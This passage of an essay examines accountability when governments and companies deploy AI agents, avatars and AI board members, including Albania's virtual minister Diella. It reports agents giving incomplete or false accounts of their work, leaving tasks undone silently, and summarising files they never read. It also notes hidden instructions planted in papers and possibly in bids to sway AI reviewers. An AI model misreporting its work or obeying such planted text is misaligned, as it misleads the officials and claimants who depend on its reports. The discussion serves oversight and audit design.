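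Published test scores would not have settled the matter. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help them examine 1,304 papers on tests for agents. They found no test that met all their criteria: realistic public-sector tasks that formed part of a whole process, and results that included cost and fairness.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

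When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short account of what it did. The same model produces both the work and the account, so whatever went wrong in the work can also make the account wrong. Staff will still be tempted to rely on the account because it is much quicker to read than the record of every step.

Suppose an agent prepares the file for Ruth, the invented claimant whose record wrongly says she can walk 200 metres. It tries to open her consultant's report, finds it missing and continues without it. It then writes that it has reviewed the available evidence and found no reason to change the award. This might all be true, but the official reading it would not know that the most important document was missing.

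An agent may also leave work undone and give no account of it. In just over half of the open runs in *Read and Ignore*, the agent wrote no file and never stated that it needed an instruction or that the files should stay as they were. An official would have had to notice the missing work herself.

A separate log is better evidence. The software that runs the agent can record each file it opens and each action it takes, without relying on the model's description. Kozachek and Srivastava used such records to find how often agents summarised files they had not read. However, a log can show that an agent opened Ruth's medical report but not that the report affected the result. An agency could test the agent's account directly by removing an important document from a practice case and seeing whether the account mentions it.

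### Who watches the agent

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials about how their agencies supervise digital projects. Specialist units for areas such as data protection and cybersecurity review a project for approval when it starts or changes, and can often veto it. After approval, supervision mostly stops. Some project teams found the process so adversarial that they trimmed their plans before showing them to the specialists.

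This arrangement suits software that does the same thing every day, but an agent chooses new steps in every case. If an agent handles 500 cases a day and takes 20 steps in each, approving one day's steps at one minute each would take about 167 hours, which would require more than 20 officials working full time. They would soon approve steps without reading them, as people did in some of the workplaces described earlier.

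Schmitz and colleagues instead propose that the departments using the agents oversee them continuously, while a central unit coordinates this oversight and runs tests and audits. Agencies would log what agents do, assign responsibility for each part of the system and show the logs to caseworkers in terms they understand. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence for a general reform, and the proposal would put the most work on the people with the least time. The officials interviewed said that staff outside the digital units had few technical skills and already saw new oversight duties as a burden.

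The management professor Michael Santoro thinks supervision during operation comes too late. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), he argues that the important choices are what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone. He wants governments to set these limits before deployment and make suppliers show in their bids how they would enforce them. Bovens and Zouridis reached a similar conclusion about Dutch software. But designers cannot foresee every case, and limits tight enough to prevent all surprises would leave the agent with little advantage over a fixed rule set.

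Agencies could combine the two proposals by sorting actions according to how much harm they could do before anyone corrects them. An agent could search records and draft letters freely, and staff would check a random sample of its cases from start to finish. It would need a person's approval to stop a payment or send a refusal. If 10 of the 500 daily cases involved such a step, an official could spend half an hour on each and finish in five hours.

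The institution also has to name a person who is responsible for the agent. That person should be able to read its logs, suspend it without asking the supplier and reopen the cases it handled. Otherwise, they could be blamed for errors they had no power to stop or correct.

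## AI in the place of ministers and executives

A few institutions have given an AI system a senior title instead of naming a person to answer for it. The power to sign a contract or cast a vote comes from the law, not from a title, so accountability in these cases depends on who still holds that power after the appointment.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. On 11 September that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) described its announced job as overseeing public tenders and assessing each submission independently. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

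The legal documents, however, did not make Diella a member of the cabinet. A presidential decree of 12 September reappointed Rama and made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the list when the president approved the 16-member cabinet three days later. It could hardly have been, since Article 100 of the constitution requires cabinet members to be natural persons. Many people abroad missed the difference between the virtual minister and a legal one. A commentary published by CEPA, a foreign policy institute, said that Diella would manage all bids for government contracts "from now on".

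On 18 September the avatar addressed parliament by video. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", it said. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the debate on the government's programme after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had drawn the opposition into debating an avatar instead of his programme. The opposition chose to protest in that way, but parliament, the main forum to which Albanian ministers owe explanations, spent less than half an hour on a four-year programme.

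Making Rama responsible was the arrangement's best feature for accountability. He can change the system or switch it off, and he can lose his office, so he meets both conditions that Schmitz and Bryson set for bearing responsibility. Formally, then, there is no responsibility gap. But parliament would normally have a separate procurement minister to question and, if necessary, force out. Here it can question only the prime minister, whose majority can protect him.

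### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution. On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected their request by a majority.

The Court's announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed in full, begins with a principle that favours the opposition: using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. The announcement then explains why the Court could not review the decrees. It can review general rules, but the disputed wording affected only Rama. It can settle conflicts between branches of government,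 but the members of parliament were not a party to any such conflict. It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella did not hold one.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the Court described Diella as a program for processing data in public procurement, without legal personality or rights. It also lacks the defining features of a ministry, such as staff, assets and legal responsibility for its acts. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

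Diella's lack of legal status therefore worked in the government's favour. Because the program is not legally a minister, the rules on who may be one do not apply to it, and the opposition could not use them to challenge it. The government can go on calling it a minister, but the ruling should help a company that loses a tender because of Diella's assessment. The company could argue that the program had no power to decide and that some official must have made the decision and must be able to defend it.

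A human minister, by contrast, can be prosecuted. In February 2026 the same court considered the case of a deputy prime minister whom a criminal court had suspended from office during an investigation. According to the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026), the judges stressed that ministerial immunity is limited and that a minister "remains subject to criminal liability".

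### What Diella has announced and what it has decided

There is no public evidence that Diella has ever awarded or refused a contract. In October 2025 Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found the same in February. The project won an innovation award at a summit in Dubai that month.

On 17 November 2026 Diella presented a reform of public procurement, again in a video message (JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026)). Rama's speech that day shows how little of the original plan existed after 14 months (*Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency). He said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was "being prepared" to help at every stage. The system is supposed to gather information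 about each business from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It would also oversee technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of offers. According to the agency's summary, people will still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)).

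This plan is more sensible than the one from September 2025. Fetching certificates is easy to check and saves bidders real work. It is also a routine task for administrative software, and appointing software to do it would not have made headlines.

### Can a machine be bribed?

Rama's argument for Diella is worth testing seriously, because procurement corruption in Albania is a real problem and the argument is partly right. A program has no bank account or relatives who need jobs. It can apply the same criteria to every bid and leave a record that an auditor can replay. Replacing a panel of evaluators with a program also removes several people whom a bidder might bribe.

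But a bidder does not have to pay the evaluator. Suppose two firms bid to build a clinic. Firm A asks for 8 million euros, and Firm B, which has the better design, asks for 10 million. The lowest bid gets a price score of 100, and the others get proportionally less.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Price score | 100 | 80 |
| Quality score | 60 | 90 |
| Total if price counts for 70% | 88 | 83 |
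| Total if price counts for 50% | 80 | 85 |

Either weighting is defensible, and a program would apply either one without error. An official who knows that B is expensive and good can give it the contract by choosing the 50% weighting before any bids arrive, or by requiring experience that only B has. As Bovens and Zouridis would predict, the people who set up the process now make the choice that matters, so a bidder can bribe them instead.

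Automation may also make a successful bribe more valuable. Bribing one member of an evaluation panel affects one tender, while bribing someone who can alter the program might affect all of them. But auditors would have fewer people to watch. Whether this helps depends on who can change the system and whether outsiders can see a record of every change.

If the program is a language model, bidders can also try to fool it. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* found academic papers containing instructions, hidden from human readers, that told AI reviewers to give only positive assessments. A company could hide similar instructions in its bid.

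The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella, has since come under investigation. In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under measures that included house arrest. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors say officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director and two owners of technology companies. By August 2026 courts had ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets, but nobody had been indicted.

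These allegations do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but they illustrate why it matters who runs it. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Even if bids are scored honestly, losing bidders can be coerced into not contesting the results.

A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) argues that an AI overseer means little in a country where the ruling party has captured nearly all state institutions. That seems too sweeping, since Albanian prosecutors investigated the agency that built the prime minister's AI overseer. But they did so with ordinary powers of search and seizure, not with the AI's help.

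Rama also cites figures that weaken the case for an AI minister. He says that contracts negotiated directly, without prior notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted just one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. If the figures are right, Albania achieved these results before Diella had assessed any bids. The figures are imperfect measures of honesty, because companies that collude can submit sham offers to make a rigged tender look competitive.

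The government could test its claim before relying on Diella by running the system on old tenders, including some that prosecutors now believe were rigged, and publishing how often it flagged the suspect tenders and how often it flagged clean ones. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders.

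### Whose face is it?

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor with a career of almost 40 years. Her court filing says that in December 2024 she agreed to their use in the e-Albania chatbot for one year. She learned that Diella had been made a minister when she watched the new cabinet's presentation on television. Strangers now call her "Minister Diella".

Bisha is seeking one million euros in a lawsuit against Rama, the cabinet, AKSHI and the company that helped produce the avatar. The government says the claim has no basis. Elton Peppo, a law lecturer in Tirana, told Shehu that the main issue is data protection, because a face and a voice are personal data and any use beyond the agreed purpose is a breach. The use of her face also became political, since she lent it to a guide to government forms and the government later used it to defend itself in parliament.

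Some executives have chosen to have AI avatars of themselves speak to investors. In May 2025 an avatar of Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the head of the payments company Klarna, presented its quarterly results in a video. The same week Eric Yuan of Zoom used one for his opening remarks on a call with investors. Neither case shifted much power to AI. When an avatar reads an approved script, the company answers for it as it would for a press release. Investors learn more from asking unscripted questions on a results call. If an avatar answered those questions too, investors could no longer see how the chief executive reacts to unwelcome ones.

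Klarna went a little further with a telephone line where customers could give feedback to an AI version of Siemiatkowski. By Davies's standard, what happens to the complaint matters more than whose voice is on the line. A customer who believes the boss has heard her may also be less likely to complain to someone who could help.

Companies that get their staff used to taking messages from an official avatar also make deepfake fraud easier, unless they have a firm rule that nobody moves money on the basis of a video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million US dollars after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

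### AI on company boards

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, had said that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, but VITAL was never legally a director, and the firm later described it as an observer. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC appointed its system, Aiden Insight, as a non-voting observer.

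Company law in many countries does not allow software to be a director. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person. Germany requires the same of management board members, and Australia requires directors to be individuals aged at least 18. Britain allows one company to be a director of another if at least one director is a human being, but a program is neither a human being nor a company. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies also reserves board seats for natural persons, so SKAI's vote probably has no legal force unless special legislation for the fund says otherwise.

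That doubt matters most when the AI system's vote decides the outcome. If a board has eight people and an AI system, and the people split four to four, the system's vote in favor would pass the motion. Opponents could then go to court and argue that the motion never had a majority. A company would be wiser to let the system advise and have only the people vote.

Directors can take advice from software and delegate much of their work, but they remain responsible for supervising it. British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. After a single trader's losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, English judges held that directors who delegate a task must still understand the business well enough to supervise whoever does it. An Australian court ruled similarly in 2011, after directors of the property group Centro approved accounts that misclassified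 large debts due within a year. It held that they could not leave the matter to managers and auditors. A court would probably also find fault with a director who votes as an AI recommends without reading the papers.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. The statute uses the word "persons", so it is unclear whether a director can claim this protection for relying directly on a program. She would be safer relying on a named officer who had tested the program and could explain its limits to the board, which would also give shareholders someone to question.

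Boards should also ask who controls the AI adviser. Whoever chooses the documents the system receives and writes its instructions can influence every recommendation, perhaps without attending a meeting. British law calls a person whose instructions a board usually follows a *shadow director*, and such a person can owe a director's duties. A court could conceivably treat someone who steers a board through its software as a shadow director, but only if the board usually followed the software's recommendations.

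### The Wade Test

Most executives who use AI do so less visibly, to write messages. Prithwiraj Choudhury, Bart Vanneste and Amirhossein Zohrehvand studied this in *The Wade Test*, an experiment at the software company Zapier. They trained a bot on past communications of Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster. Employees then read answers written by Foster or the bot, guessed who had written each one and rated how helpful it was.

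Foster's staff guessed correctly 59% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. If they recognised the author for certain in a share *k* of cases and guessed at random in the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.59, so *k* = 0.18. On that assumption, they could tell in fewer than one case in five, even though they worked for him and knew they were taking a test. They would presumably notice less in a busy week.

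Employees rated answers as less helpful when they believed the bot had written them, even when Foster had written them himself. People may mark down whatever they think a machine wrote. But the study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so some employees may instead have assumed that unhelpful answers came from the bot. A second study, which used statements by the heads of listed companies, found a similar pattern.

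Later research makes the first reading more likely. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman (2025) surveyed 1,100 professionals about messages from supervisors. When the supervisor had used AI only lightly, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when AI had done most of the writing. An executive who wants to be trusted therefore has a short-term reason not to disclose using AI, but also a good reason to fear discovery.

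Helpfulness ratings also don't measure what staff most need from a message in the chief executive's name. Suppose an employee asks whether her team is safe from redundancy. The bot can produce a warm, typical answer from Foster's past writing, but it has no access to what he agreed with the board that morning. Even a true answer from the bot is not a promise from him unless he has read it and stands by it. By O'Neill's standard, staff have good reason to trust such a message less.

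There is much less evidence on executives than on public officials. The evidence on avatars and AI board members is largely companies' own statements, and companies have an interest in sounding advanced. The Wade Test covers one technology company, whose staff are unusually comfortable with automation. Its bot is also old by now, so the 59% figure may overstate how well people could spot a current one. These experiments also measured reactions to text. They cannot show how an employee would respond if an avatar refused her a pay rise, or whether she would blame the boss, as people in experiments tend to blame the supervisors of AI systems. A company could find out by letting staff appeal the avatar's decisions to the executive and publishing how often the executive changed them.
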